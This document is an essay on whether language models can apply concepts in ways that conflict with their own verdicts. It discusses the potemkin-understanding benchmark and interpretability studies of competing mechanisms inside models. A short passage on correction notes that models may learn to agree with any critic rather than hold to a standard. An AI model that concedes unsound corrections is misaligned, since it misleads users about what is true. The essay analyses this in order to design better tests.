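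Ginsborg's account allows for slips. If someone forgets to carry and answers 115 to 68 + 57, her answer is a mistake, on this account, because she has not done what she is disposed to regard as appropriate. Smith, who always answers 28 to 19 + 19, is a harder case. If 28 always strikes him as fitting, he seems to mean something other than addition and to be right by his own meaning.

Suppose instead that Smith always writes 28 but that, whenever he looks at the sum again, 38 strikes him as the fitting answer. His use of "+" would then diverge from his sense of how it should be used. It is unclear what he would mean by "+" on Ginsborg's account, since she identifies meaning with a single disposition to give an answer and find it fitting. Amending the account so that his sense of fit decides what he means would weaken the connection she wanted between meaning and people's actual patterns of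 response.

### Learning a rule from examples

Pettit imagines creatures who resemble us but do not yet follow rules, and asks how they might start. A few examples can make them sensitive to a pattern, as training can teach a pigeon to peck at triangular doors. When they hunt and forage together, they have to attend to the kinds of thing they are looking for, and they invent names such as "tigroo" for a kind of animal. At this stage none of them can try to use the name correctly and fail. If an animal counts as a tigroo for one of them whenever it prompts her to say "tigroo", she can't be wrong, and if a companion disagrees, the two of them may walk away.

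Teaching changes this, because teacher and learner assume they are trying to pick out the same property. When they disagree, at least one of them must have poor evidence or be reacting to it in a distorted way. They can often find out which of them it is by asking others, and in time they learn to recognise common hindrances, such as being too far away, without asking anyone. They side with the majority because it is usually a good guide to the property, not for social ease. But even a majority can be wrong. Pettit mentions a recent suggestion that earlier generations missed the colour violet, which began to appear in paintings only from the 1860s.

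This view leaves more room for divergence than Ginsborg's proposal does, as Pettit's remark about colour blindness helps to show. A colour-blind person who has compared her colour judgements with other people's knows that she can't reliably tell some colours apart by eye. If she sorts socks by eye every week, she will keep mixing up the same colours and keep believing that some of the pairs are probably wrong. Her way of sorting is stable, and so is her conflicting belief about how the socks should be sorted.

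However, Pettit also thinks that someone who has mastered a basic concept such as *red* is disposed to apply it correctly when nothing interferes. Someone with normal eyes who kept misapplying *red* in good light would not have mastered it, so on his account someone who has mastered a concept can make a stable error only if something interferes. If the neighbouring lines led GPT-4o to write "soft", and it supplied a real rhyme once those lines changed, we could say that those lines interfered. If it failed whatever the other lines were, we would need to find something else that interfered or doubt that it had mastered rhyme.

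### Conforming to norms and taking part in them

Learning from examples that people have produced does not by itself make a language model answerable to people's standards. *Norm Participation Grounds Language* (Schlangen, 2022) distinguishes *norm conformance* from *norm participation*. A captioning program that outputs "there is a tiger" when given a picture of a tiger conforms to a norm. A speaker participates in the norm if she also treats it as a reason that people can offer, ask for and dispute. If you call a leopard a tiger, I can point out that tigers have stripes and leopards have spots. You can then deny that the animal has spots, or ask who says the word should be used that way.

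Children enter such exchanges early. Schlangen cites Golinkoff's finding that about half of infants' attempts to communicate between twelve and eighteen months of age led to some kind of repair, in which speakers sort out a misunderstanding. Adults occasionally take their disputes to court, as in 1893, when the US Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes are vegetables for tax purposes.

Schlangen answers the objection that a model accurate enough never to need correcting would be indistinguishable from a participant. He replies that this assumes the data already contain a single set of correct norms, which is unlikely for a category like *weed*. Writing in 2022 about models such as GPT-3, he concluded that language systems were capable only of conformance. But chat models now routinely respond to a challenge with a reason, a counterargument or an apology.

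The case for calling these newer models participants rests largely on training with human feedback, in which people rate or compare a model's replies and developers adjust the model towards the replies people prefer. This resembles teaching more than pretraining does. Wittgenstein thought people teach rules partly through "expressions of agreement, rejection, expectation, encouragement", and raters express agreement and rejection. A model trained this way has learned from what people accept as well as what they write. Fenoglio (2026) reports in *Asymmetric Communication* that, in the related debate about moral agency, some philosophers think a sufficiently complex artificial system could in principle have the necessary capacities, including normative judgment.

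Fenoglio himself denies that any capacity could make a model a participant. Drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, he argues that participants occupy a position among people who hold one another to account. They take on commitments, others can challenge and sanction them, and they bear the consequences if they were not entitled to what they said. When people use a language model, only the people do any of this, since they judge whether its output is correct and answer for the results of relying on it. A more capable model would be in the same position, so no test of its behaviour could show that it was a participant. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems a different position.

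Human feedback doesn't establish participation, because a trainer's rewards also shape a parrot's responses, and raters may reward a reply for being agreeable rather than correct. But Fenoglio's criterion determines who is accountable for a wrong answer, not whether a model can diverge from its own standard. It gives the same result for a model that accepts only sound corrections as for one that accepts every correction, even though the second gives no sign of having a standard that its applications could violate.

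### What a response to correction can show

Suppose a user complains about GPT-4o's poem and the model answers, "You're right, 'soft' doesn't rhyme with 'out'." The model appears to back down as the arthritis patient did, but it would give the same answer if it had merely learned to agree with critics. In that case, it would agree just as readily if the line had ended in "about" and the user had wrongly complained about that. It would be giving way for the sake of social ease, in Pettit's terms, and its agreement would not be evidence of what it believes about rhyme.

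A model's acceptance of corrections is evidence that it has a standard only to the extent that acceptance depends on whether the corrections are sound, so a test has to include unsound ones. Suppose model A accepts 95 of 100 sound corrections and 90 of 100 unsound ones, while model B accepts 80 of the sound ones and 10 of the unsound ones. Model A accepts about twice as many corrections, but model B's responses are much better evidence that it has a standard.

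We should also check whether the model can use the reasons it gives. If it explains that "soft" and "out" don't rhyme because their vowels differ, it should be able to find the same fault in lines nobody has mentioned, and it should leave good rhymes alone. Similarly, we would expect the patient to take back what he said about arthritis in a friend's thigh. If a model gives a reason but can't apply it to other cases, the reason may just be a phrase that often follows a complaint.

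A correction can also teach the learner something new. The doctor told the patient what arthritis is, so the patient's giving up his claim shows that he trusted the doctor, not that he already believed arthritis affects only the joints. A user can find out what a model already believes by challenging it without giving away the answer. She could ask it to check every line ending against the rhyme scheme, or tell it that one reader accepts the rhyme and another rejects it.

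A person who accepted the same correction every evening and repeated the mistake every morning would seem forgetful or insincere. But a model with fixed parameters carries nothing from one conversation to the next unless its developers have added some form of memory, so a repeated mistake doesn't show that it never accepted the correction. If a model misapplied a concept in the same way in every new conversation, and each time rejected that answer under a neutral challenge while standing by its correct ones, it would have a stable disposition to apply the concept one way and an equally stable verdict that this was wrong.

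## The view that divergence shows a language model does not understand

If a person keeps applying a concept in ways that conflict with her own verdicts, we can say that she falls short of a standard she accepts. Mancoridis and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion about language models, which is that a model that defines a concept correctly and then misuses it has not understood it. Their argument depends on comparing how people and models get concepts wrong.

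### Keystones and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a set of rules for classifying things. *Haiku* is a concept because its rules separate haikus from other poems, while Lincoln's birth in 1809 is only a fact. Let *X* be the set of all strings of text that are relevant to a concept, including possible definitions of it and possible examples. An *interpretation* of the concept is a function

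*f* : *X* → {0, 1},

which gives 1 to the strings it counts as valid and 0 to the rest. One interpretation, *f*\*, is correct. The set *F*ₕ contains every interpretation that a person might have, and each member of it other than *f*\* is a way for a person to misunderstand the concept.

A teacher can't ask a student about every possible poem, but on this account she doesn't need to, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few predictable ways, and a few good questions will expose all of them. Let *f*\* be the correct interpretation of a concept and *F*ₕ the set of ways people might interpret it. A *keystone* is a minimal set of strings *S* such that any interpretation in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* must be *f*\*.

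Suppose people interpret "haiku" only in the first four ways in this table, and we show them three poems whose lines have the given numbers of syllables.

| Interpretation | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 6-6-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables (correct) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Three lines with 17 syllables in total | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Any three short lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
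| A language model's interpretation | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The 5-7-5 poem and the 6-6-5 poem together form a keystone, because only a person with the correct interpretation would accept the first and reject the second. Neither poem is enough alone. The model in the last row also gives the right answer for both, but it accepts the 5-8-5 poem. It therefore has *potemkin understanding*, meaning that its interpretation matches *f*\* on a whole keystone but differs from *f*\* elsewhere. The 5-8-5 poem is a *potemkin*, named after the Potemkin villages, which were supposedly facades built to look like real settlements.

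Let *F*ₗ be the set of interpretations that a language model might have. The main formal result is that a keystone is a valid test for models if *F*ₗ = *F*ₕ. This condition matters because developers often test models on exams written for people, such as the Advanced Placement exams that American school students take. These exams can show that a student understands a concept because they detect the mistakes students make, but they may not detect the mistakes models make.

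Mancoridis and colleagues also make the stronger claim that such tests are valid only if models misunderstand concepts as people do. That doesn't follow, because a test is invalid only if some model passes it and still misunderstands the concept. A model that accepted the 5-8-5 and 6-6-5 poems and rejected the 5-7-5 poem would have an interpretation that no person has, but it would still fail the keystone.

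Kripke's quus illustrates the worry behind this view. Someone who meant quus by "+" would pass any arithmetic exam that kept to numbers below 57. Teachers can ignore this possibility because no pupil interprets "+" that way, but we have no similar assurance about a language model. I think this is the most convincing part of the argument, and it doesn't depend on how often models fail.

The definition of understanding is less convincing because it is so strict. A learner doesn't understand a concept if her interpretation differs from *f*\* on a single string, so someone who miscounts the syllables in one long word would not understand *haiku*. Presumably we should excuse such slips, but the framework has no rule for this, and any such rule would face the difficulties that dispositionalists have with ideal conditions.

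### The benchmark

Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.3, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The 32 concepts included 12 literary techniques, 9 concepts from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The researchers asked each model to define each concept and graded the 224 definitions themselves. Of these, 211 (94.2 per cent) were correct. A correct definition served as the keystone, and the researchers then looked at how the model used the concept in three tasks.

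In the *classification* task, a model had to label each example as an instance of the concept or not. The researchers wrote some of the literary examples and took others from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers collected 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and three psychologists judged whether each post showed each of two biases. The researchers treated the majority view as the correct answer. This task produced 2,030 responses.

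In the *generation* task, a model had to produce an example under constraints, such as an analogy about gratitude that contains the word "gravity" and no adjectives, or a description of a situation that shows two biases but not a third. Each model responded once for each concept, giving 224 responses. The researchers graded the literary examples, a program graded the games, and psychologists graded the biases.

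In the *editing* task, a model had to change an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance of the concept. One poem, for instance, had most of its first line missing:

*\_\_\_ man*
*It's better for you to wane*
*Let it float away*

GPT-4o correctly said that a haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables, but it failed to add the four syllables needed before "man". Of the 791 editing responses, 630 were about game theory, so the overall result for editing mostly reflects performance on game theory.

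The *potemkin rate* is the proportion of wrong responses among cases where the model had defined the concept correctly. It was 0.55 for classification, 0.40 for generation and 0.40 for editing. (One version of the paper has 0.44 for classification in its main table, but the seven models' rates in that table average 0.55.)

The classification rate is doubled so that guessing, which would be wrong half the time, scores 1. The models actually misclassified about 27.5 per cent of the examples. Some readers have complained, fairly, that this scaling makes the failures look worse than they were. The other two rates are not doubled, so it would be a mistake to halve them too. The detailed results confirm that they are not doubled. Llama's rate for generating examples of biases was 0.10, and it gave at most 11 responses. One failure in ten gives 0.10, but if the researchers had doubled the rate,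 even one failure in eleven would have given 0.18.

### What the failures have in common

The rates vary a great deal between domains. These are the averages across the seven models, with classification still doubled:

| Task | Literary techniques | Game theory | Psychological biases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Generation | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.16 |
| Editing | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.29 |

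Models are very good at writing examples of psychological biases but very bad at recognising them, which would be odd if all these failures came from a lack of understanding. The psychologists' labels may be part of the explanation. In one post, a 19-year-old man worries because his girlfriend guards her phone, and the psychologists had to decide whether he was showing *naive cynicism*, which means assuming that other people are more selfish than oneself. Reasonable people could disagree, and a model that sided with the minority would be marked wrong.

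Game theory shows the opposite pattern, perhaps because of the constraints in the prompts. Gemini and Qwen failed every generation task in this field, although Gemini classified about 82 per cent of the examples correctly. An outcome is *Pareto optimal* if nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. One prompt for this concept asked for a game with three options for each player, a specified number of Pareto optimal outcomes, and sometimes no repeated payoffs. Someone could understand Pareto optimality and still make a mistake in constructing such a game.

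The grading may also contain errors. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Potemkin Understanding*, a page of questions and answers that seem to come from the original experiment, includes a story about John and Alexa choosing what to wear on a date. The models had to turn it into a *symmetric game*, where payoffs depend on what the players do and not on who they are. GPT-4o gave both players 3 if they both dress up, 5 if they both dress down and −10 if they dress differently, and the grader accepted this. Gemini gave the same payoffs, except with 2 in place of 3, and the grader rejected it. Unless Gemini made a mistake later in its answer, the grader marked a correct application as a failure.

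Other failures are much harder to blame on the label or the constraints. In another question, a woman is upset because her husband won't try a cake she has made. The models had to add a line showing that the *IKEA effect*, the tendency to value something more because one made it oneself, was absent. DeepSeek-R1 noted in its working that the effect concerns the maker's own view of the thing, but its answer was still wrong. GPT-4o added a complaint that the husband doesn't value what she puts time into, which leaves open whether she overvalues the cake herself.

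### Whether a definition shows understanding in people

Many students pass exams by memorising definitions and standard types of problem, without understanding much. So a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept and misuses it may resemble a student who has crammed. Mancoridis and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they mention that we might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until we have seen her use it a few times.

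They therefore tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications, and checked whether the model would then answer ten more questions about the concept correctly. Models did so 19 per cent of the time when the keystone was the definition alone and 40 per cent when it included four classifications, which the researchers call a modest gain.

But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding test. If 5 per cent of the labels were wrong or debatable, a model with perfect understanding would get ten in a row only about 60 per cent of the time. A model with the same 27.5 per cent chance of error on every question would do so about 4 per cent of the time. The figure of 19 per cent, which leaves out models that did no better than chance, is higher than this, which suggests that models handle some concepts much better than others. If so, a few correct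 uses help to show which concepts a model handles well, as they do with a student.

The benchmark also has no human baseline. To show that people who can define these concepts would not make these mistakes, researchers would have to give such people the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues instead present selected failures that they think no competent person would make. Some are persuasive, such as the model Mistral offering "glow" and "leather" as a *slant rhyme*, a pair of words that nearly rhyme. But we can't infer from a selection of bad answers whether people would fail 5 per cent of the tasks or 25 per cent.

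Some evidence counts against a sharp contrast between people and models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave everyday problems about cause and effect to 142 people and 46 models. The people averaged 71 per cent, small changes in wording often led both groups into error, and their patterns of error were similar. However, some of the most accurate models resembled people less closely, including DeepSeek-R1 (90 per cent) and GPT-5.2 (87 per cent). Neither the people nor the models had to define a concept before using it, so the experiment is evidence about whether models err differently from people, but not about whether people can define the concepts they misuse.

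### The incoherence test

The potemkin rates don't show that a model disagrees with its own applications. Mistral, for example, might sincerely judge that "glow" and "leather" nearly rhyme. A model also expresses what it takes to be correct when it says whether something is a true instance of a concept, so classification failures show a conflict between two such expressions, its definition and its judgment of a case.

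Mancoridis and colleagues ran a separate test that comes much closer to measuring divergence. They asked nine models (the original seven plus OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini) to write five instances and five non-instances of each concept, which gave 2,880 texts. They then showed each model its own texts, each in a new conversation, and asked whether the text was an instance of the concept. They counted how often the verdict conflicted with what the model had been asked to write, and doubled the result to get an *incoherence score*.

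The overall score was 0.22, so a model's own outputs conflicted in about 11 per cent of cases. Most of the incoherence came from GPT-4o, which had the highest score (0.64), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.61). The other seven models averaged only 0.11, or about one conflict in every 18 texts, and o3-mini had the lowest score (0.03).

A model scores about 1 if it answers at random, or if it says "yes" every time, since half its texts are supposed to be non-instances. A model that always rejected its own work would score 2. Claude scored 1.04 for game theory, so we couldn't tell from its verdicts which texts it had meant as instances. This is a serious failure, but it isn't a stable belief that its own applications are wrong. It would help to know how often each model rejected its own instances and accepted its own non-instances.

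The texts sometimes gave away the answer too. Stanford AIMS Lab shows a passage in which Gemini wrote that it was about to give a non-example of the *spotlight effect*, the tendency to overestimate how much other people notice us. Gemini could then give a matching verdict just by reading that statement. Such giveaways would make models look more coherent than they are.

GPT-4o got one such question wrong even though its text contained the answer. It wrote about *iterated dominance*, a way of simplifying a game by repeatedly removing options that are worse whatever the other player does. It described a game in which no option could be removed, correctly explained why, and called it a non-example. Yet when it judged the passage, it said this was an instance of iterated dominance, much as ChatGPT rejected its own correct answer to 7 + 8. The wording of the question may have contributed to the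 error, since it asked whether "the following" was an instance of iterated dominance, and the passage began by explaining what iterated dominance is.

A low score isn't evidence of understanding either. In another of the Lab's examples, Gemini wrote about a hiring manager who favours extroverts to illustrate "Demanding Bias", and then agreed that this was an instance of it. The term isn't on the paper's list of 32 concepts. Gemini was consistent about the term, but it would be just as consistent if it had made up the meaning.

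Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that models misuse concepts because their grasp of them is incoherent, not merely mistaken. This fits GPT-4o and Claude better than DeepSeek-R1, which had an incoherence score of 0.04 but failed 39 per cent of the generation tasks and 52 per cent of the editing tasks. Perhaps R1 would be inconsistent more often on harder tasks, but on the published results it looks more like the poet who consistently believes in 5-8-5 haikus than like a model with an incoherent grasp of concepts.

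### Models without a single interpretation

A model that rejects its own examples has no single interpretation *f*, but the formal definition of potemkin understanding assumes that it has one. Let *x* be the poem that GPT-4o completed with "soft". The model treated the poem as valid when it offered it as an ABAB poem, so *f*(*x*) = 1. But its definition of ABAB and its statement that "out" doesn't rhyme with "soft" imply that *f*(*x*) = 0, and a function can't give both values for the same poem.

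In a footnote, Mancoridis and colleagues leave open how to translate a model's outputs into ones and zeros. If we go by its verdicts, GPT-4o is right about this poem and the poem is not a potemkin. If we go by what it writes, the poem is a potemkin, but the model's correct verdict doesn't count. Either way, the definition doesn't capture the strange fact that the same model produced both the writing and the correct verdict.

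We could repair the framework by giving each learner two functions. Let *g*(*x*) = 1 if the learner would offer *x* as a valid instance, and let *v*(*x*) = 1 if it would judge *x* to be valid. The examples then come apart:

| Example | Offers it: *g*(*x*) | Accepts it: *v*(*x*) | Correct: *f*\*(*x*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's ABAB poem | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A 5-8-5 poem by the mistaken haiku writer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
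| ChatGPT's answer of 15 to 7 + 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Only the ABAB poem is both a misapplication and a mismatch between application and verdict.

With this repair, human interpretations would also have to become pairs of functions, and a definition would be a keystone only if nobody who gave it could have a *g* that conflicted with *f*\*. This claim is much stronger than the claim that people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Many people can hear that they are singing out of tune and still can't sing in tune. If people can also define a rhyme scheme, recognise when a poem breaks it and still keep breaking it, GPT-4o's combination of answers would not be unique to machines. We would then need another reason to say that it shows a lack of understanding, especially if one mechanism in the model writes the poem and another judges it.

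### The automated "lower bound"

Mancoridis and colleagues also developed a procedure that doesn't need people to label examples. It starts with questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. When a model answers a question correctly, the procedure continues in four steps:

1. The model writes five new questions about the same concept.
2. It answers each of them.
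3. It rewrites each answer to contain a subtle error.
4. In separate queries, it grades the original answers and the altered ones.

If the model understands the concept, it should accept the original answers and reject the altered ones. The researchers measured how often it did otherwise and doubled that rate. The doubled rate was 0.62 overall, so the model's grades differed from the expected ones in about 31 per cent of cases.

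In one example, Claude correctly answered that people who share great-grandparents but not grandparents are second cousins. It then wrote a question asking how two people are related if one's father's grandfather and the other's mother's grandfather were brothers. It correctly answered that they are third cousins, but then graded this answer as incorrect.

The researchers call the rate a lower bound on misunderstanding. They argue that a model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when it answered, if the answer was wrong, or when it graded, if the answer was right. If the model accepts a wrong answer, the procedure misses a misunderstanding, so the true rate can only be higher.

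This argument treats every error as a misunderstanding. A model that understood every concept perfectly but, by chance, gave the wrong grade one time in ten would still have a potemkin rate of 0.20.

Ambiguous questions cause a similar problem. The model writes the questions itself, and some may have two defensible answers. It could give one answer and grade by the other without misunderstanding anything. The grading prompt makes such a mismatch more likely. It instructs the model to accept an answer only if all of it, including the reasoning, is completely correct, so the model could reject a right answer because of a careless sentence in the explanation.

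The argument for a lower bound also doesn't cover the altered answers, where the procedure counts a failure when the model *accepts* an answer. The model may have missed the error because it misunderstood the concept, but it may also have overlooked it, as people do when they proofread their own writing. Or the alteration may have left the answer correct, so the model was right to accept it. The researchers had good reason to include altered answers, since they wanted to catch models that approve of everything. But such a model would score 1, and Gemini, Llama and Qwen scored between 0.82 and 0.86, so their scores might mainly show that they are lenient graders.

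Even if every unexpected grade revealed a misunderstanding, the lower bound would be 31 per cent of cases. Doubling the rate makes it easier to compare with guessing, but it doesn't change the number of cases in which something went wrong.

The two automatic tests also rank the models differently. Gemini had one of the lowest incoherence scores on one test, 0.09, and the highest potemkin rate on the other, 0.86. Claude had nearly the highest incoherence score, 0.61, and the lowest potemkin rate, 0.36. Across the nine models, the correlation between the two measures is about −0.5. Nine models are too few to establish a negative correlation, but we would expect a positive one if both tests measured how incoherent a model's concepts are.

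### Evidence from later models

All of the models in the paper date from 2024 or early 2025, so its failure rates are weak evidence about current models. No one seems to have published a rerun of the benchmark on later ones. Stanford AIMS Lab lists results for 11 models, including GPT-4.5, which is missing from the paper's tables and scored 97 per cent. But the Lab has answers for only 15 per cent of the model-question combinations, so different models answered different questions. The leader, o3-mini, scored 98.6 per cent, which is almost exactly what its incoherence score of 0.03 implies. It was probably tested only on its own examples, which are much easier than the constrained tasks.

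*CORE* (2025) found a similar gap in mathematics. It took multiple-choice exercises that GPT-4o had failed because of conceptual errors and asked the model to describe the concept involved, such as linear independence. In most cases, the description was accurate. This is more evidence that GPT-4o could define concepts it misapplied, but it concerns the same model. And because the study used only exercises that GPT-4o had failed, it can't show how often the model fails after giving a good definition.

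*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) reports a more recent result on how models reason about other people's minds. On a test called SimpleToM, models scored much higher on explicit questions than on applied ones, which ask the model to predict or judge someone's behaviour. The gap ranged from 21.0 to 71.9 percentage points across models. These questions don't ask for definitions, so the result is related to the earlier finding but doesn't replicate it.

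The researchers could partly close the gap by giving the models help in the prompt or by training them further. Further training might have taught the models something new, so improvement after it is weak evidence that they already had the ability. Improvement with help in the prompt is better evidence, provided that the help doesn't supply the answer. If a model applies what it knows when told to work step by step, its earlier failure shows that we couldn't rely on it to use its knowledge, not that it lacked the knowledge.

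A new version of the potemkin benchmark could measure divergence directly by asking models to judge the applications they had got wrong. In the original generation task, the models failed about 84 times after defining the concept correctly, but the paper doesn't report how they judged those answers.

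## The view that divergence comes from separate mechanisms in one model

When a model defines a concept and then applies it badly, Mancoridis and colleagues infer that it doesn't understand the concept. Queloz and Beckmann think this inference relies on a picture of understanding that fits people better than language models. People usually use a single understanding of a concept to explain it, judge cases and apply it, so failure at one task casts doubt on the others. Queloz and Beckmann call this picture *monophonic* and describe language models as *polyphonic*, because each output comes from many parallel mechanisms that differ in reliability. If some mechanisms produce a model's verdicts and others largely control its writing, GPT-4o could have written "soft" and still reject it for good reasons.

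### How one network can hold several mechanisms

A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each word, it keeps a long list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which every layer reads and adds to. *Attention heads* add information from earlier words, and *neurons* process the information at each word and add the result. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every possible next word. Queloz and Beckmann compare this to a jury that works in shifts. Each morning, new jurors read the earlier notes and add their own, good or bad, and the jury must eventually deliver one verdict.

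A *feature* is a direction of change in this list of numbers that represents something, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers pushed a model's numbers further in that direction, the model kept bringing up the bridge. A *circuit* is a set of components, usually spread over several layers, that together carry out a procedure such as addition.

Because components add to a shared list, the final score of a word *t* is roughly the sum of what each component contributes to it:

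*s*(*t*) = *s*₁(*t*) + *s*₂(*t*) + … + *s*ₙ(*t*).

Suppose one reliable head adds 3 points to the right word's score, while ten unreliable components each add 0.5 to the same wrong word's score. The wrong word then scores higher, 5 to 3. So a model can consistently give the wrong answer even though one of its components is always right. If we double the head's contribution, the right word scores higher, 6 to 5. A different question about the same concept may also change the contributions enough for the right word to score higher.

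### Addition and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model described the schoolbook method for this sum but ran two other calculations in parallel. The researchers approximated part of the network with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, then traced how the features influenced one another in producing the answer, in a diagram called an *attribution graph*. One path estimates the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60", and the other finds the last digit by combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9.

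The model also uses the feature for 6 and 9 when nobody has asked for a sum. One text cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, and the model had to predict the year of publication, 1995. That year is 1959 plus the volume number, and the feature was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the feature affects the output.

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but that training shaped how it adds by a different route. This is plausible, but their experiment doesn't establish it. They traced the graph back from the answer "95" and found the same features as in the plain sum. They did not trace Haiku's explanation, so we don't know whether any of the addition features helped produce it.

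In another of their experiments, Haiku completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Before it wrote any of the second line, features for the rhyming sound had activated features for "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed these features or inserted others, the probabilities for the line's last word changed accordingly. They found such planning in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed it or because the model doesn't always plan. If it doesn't always plan, a model could have a good mechanism for rhyming and not use it in some poems.

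These examples are hand-picked successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases it revealed only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Form and content in syllogisms

Queloz and Beckmann's example of conflicting mechanisms comes from logic. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave language models arguments to complete, such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are", and counted an answer as correct if the model assigned "C" a higher probability than "B". They studied the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, whose average performance was more than five times that of the smallest version.

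To find the circuit, the researchers ran the model on an intact argument and on a corrupted one, in which a new letter replaced the second "B" so that the premises no longer connected. They then copied the activity of one component at a time from the intact run into the corrupted run and measured how far this restored the preference for "C". The early layers favoured "B", apparently because they repeat the first premise. The model gets the right answer partly by suppressing this wrong one. Some heads detect that "B" has occurred twice, a head in layer 11 lowers its score, and later heads carry "C" to the end.

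Disabling these heads damaged performance, and the model could do the task with only these heads working. The circuit was also necessary when the researchers replaced the letters with words, as in "All pilots are people. All people are blond." But with words, other heads that carry knowledge about the world also contributed to the result.

Queloz and Beckmann describe a circuit that correctly evaluates arguments by their form until mechanisms sensitive to content override it (they also cite later work by Valentino and colleagues). They report that a model is less likely to approve the argument "apples are vegetations, vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions" than the argument "apples are edible fruits, edible fruits are fruits, so all apples are fruits". But the arguments differ in form as well as plausibility, since the first concludes "some" rather than "all" and is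 valid only if apples exist.

Kim and colleagues make the weaker claim that world knowledge partially contaminates the formal mechanism. Their task also had the model complete conclusions rather than judge them. The experiment is good evidence that mechanisms for form and for content contribute to the same application, but it doesn't show that the model would have correctly judged an argument for which it drew the wrong conclusion.

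Newer models also sometimes seem to prefer content to form. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested them on sentences with deeply nested clauses. In one case, Google's Gemini had to say what a bicycle did, and it chose "cycled around" although the grammar required "orbited". The reason given in its written reasoning was that "cycled around" made more sense. Given Haiku's account of addition, this reasoning may not describe the mechanism that produced the answer, but the wrong answer itself is consistent with a preference for content over form.

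### Brackets that a model can and can't close

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that a model can fail while containing components that would succeed. The researchers tested seven models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on unfinished lines of code such as "print(str(str(str(742", which needs four closing brackets. The models treat each run of one to four closing brackets as a single unit, so they had to choose the right unit. All seven were perfect when the answer was one or two brackets. Most did badly with three or four, and every version of GPT-2 scored 0 per cent with four.

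The researchers then checked which of the four units each attention head favoured on its own. Most heads were useless for the task, and most of the useful ones were accurate for only one number of brackets. In CodeLlama, 34 of the 1,024 heads were at least 70 per cent accurate for some number, and only seven were accurate for more than one. But one head was almost perfect for all four, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent.

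Rai and colleagues ranked the heads by reliability and multiplied the contributions of the best ones by between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to about 100 per cent with both three and four brackets. Similar changes worked for the other models, except that the smallest GPT-2 still failed with four. The researchers strengthened the same heads whatever the right answer was, and the models still did well with one and two brackets, so the heads were not simply pushing every answer towards a longer row.

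The experiment shows that unreliable components can override reliable ones, but it doesn't connect the reliable components to any belief about correct use. The researchers didn't ask the models what balanced brackets are or whether their own code was balanced. They also used correct answers to choose the heads, and the new examples they tested differed from the old ones only in a three-digit number. They acknowledge that such artificial data may have exaggerated the effect. On HumanEval, a general test of programming, strengthening 20 heads raised Llama 2's score from 11.6 to 17.1 per cent but made little difference to CodeLlama (30.5 to 29.9) or Pythia (10.4 to 11.0).

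### Four ways to fail, and a definition of understanding

Queloz and Beckmann use the term *sound circuitry* for internal structure that matches the subject closely enough, and uses the match in such a way, that it would give correct answers if the model applied it properly and let it control the output. Soundness comes in degrees and is always relative to a task and a range of cases. They distinguish four reasons why sound circuitry may be present and the output still wrong:

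| Problem | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Dormancy | The circuitry is not active | Some of Llama 3's arithmetic mechanisms respond only to a limited range of numbers |
| Misrecruitment | It is active, but the model doesn't connect it to the case properly | TaxiGPT has a good map but marks the taxi's position on it too weakly |
| Interference | Less reliable mechanisms outweigh it | The heads that favour the right number of brackets |
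| Too little computation | The model has to answer before it can complete the steps | Problems that a model solves only when it has room for working |

We can't tell from a wrong answer which of these occurred, or whether the model had any sound circuitry at all. This matters in practice because the remedies differ. A model that lacks the circuitry needs more pretraining. If the circuitry is dormant, misrecruited or outweighed, a shorter period of further training may be enough. A model that doesn't have enough computation needs to be allowed more steps.

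Queloz and Beckmann separate the *depth* of a model's understanding from its *hold*. Depth is how accurate and general the circuitry is, and hold is how reliably the model applies that circuitry correctly and lets it determine the output. Two models could each get 70 per cent of rhymes right for different reasons. One has only a rough rule based on spelling, which it always follows. The other has an excellent grasp of sounds, but the surrounding words often override it. The first model has shallow understanding with a firm hold, and the second has deep understanding with a weak hold.

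By their definition, a model understands what it is doing in a particular case if the case correctly activates sound circuitry and that circuitry controls the model's output. The circuitry can consist of several mechanisms that work only in combination, as in Haiku's addition, and different cases can rely on different circuitry. A model understands a whole subject, for a given task and range of conditions, to the extent that it produces its outputs this way.

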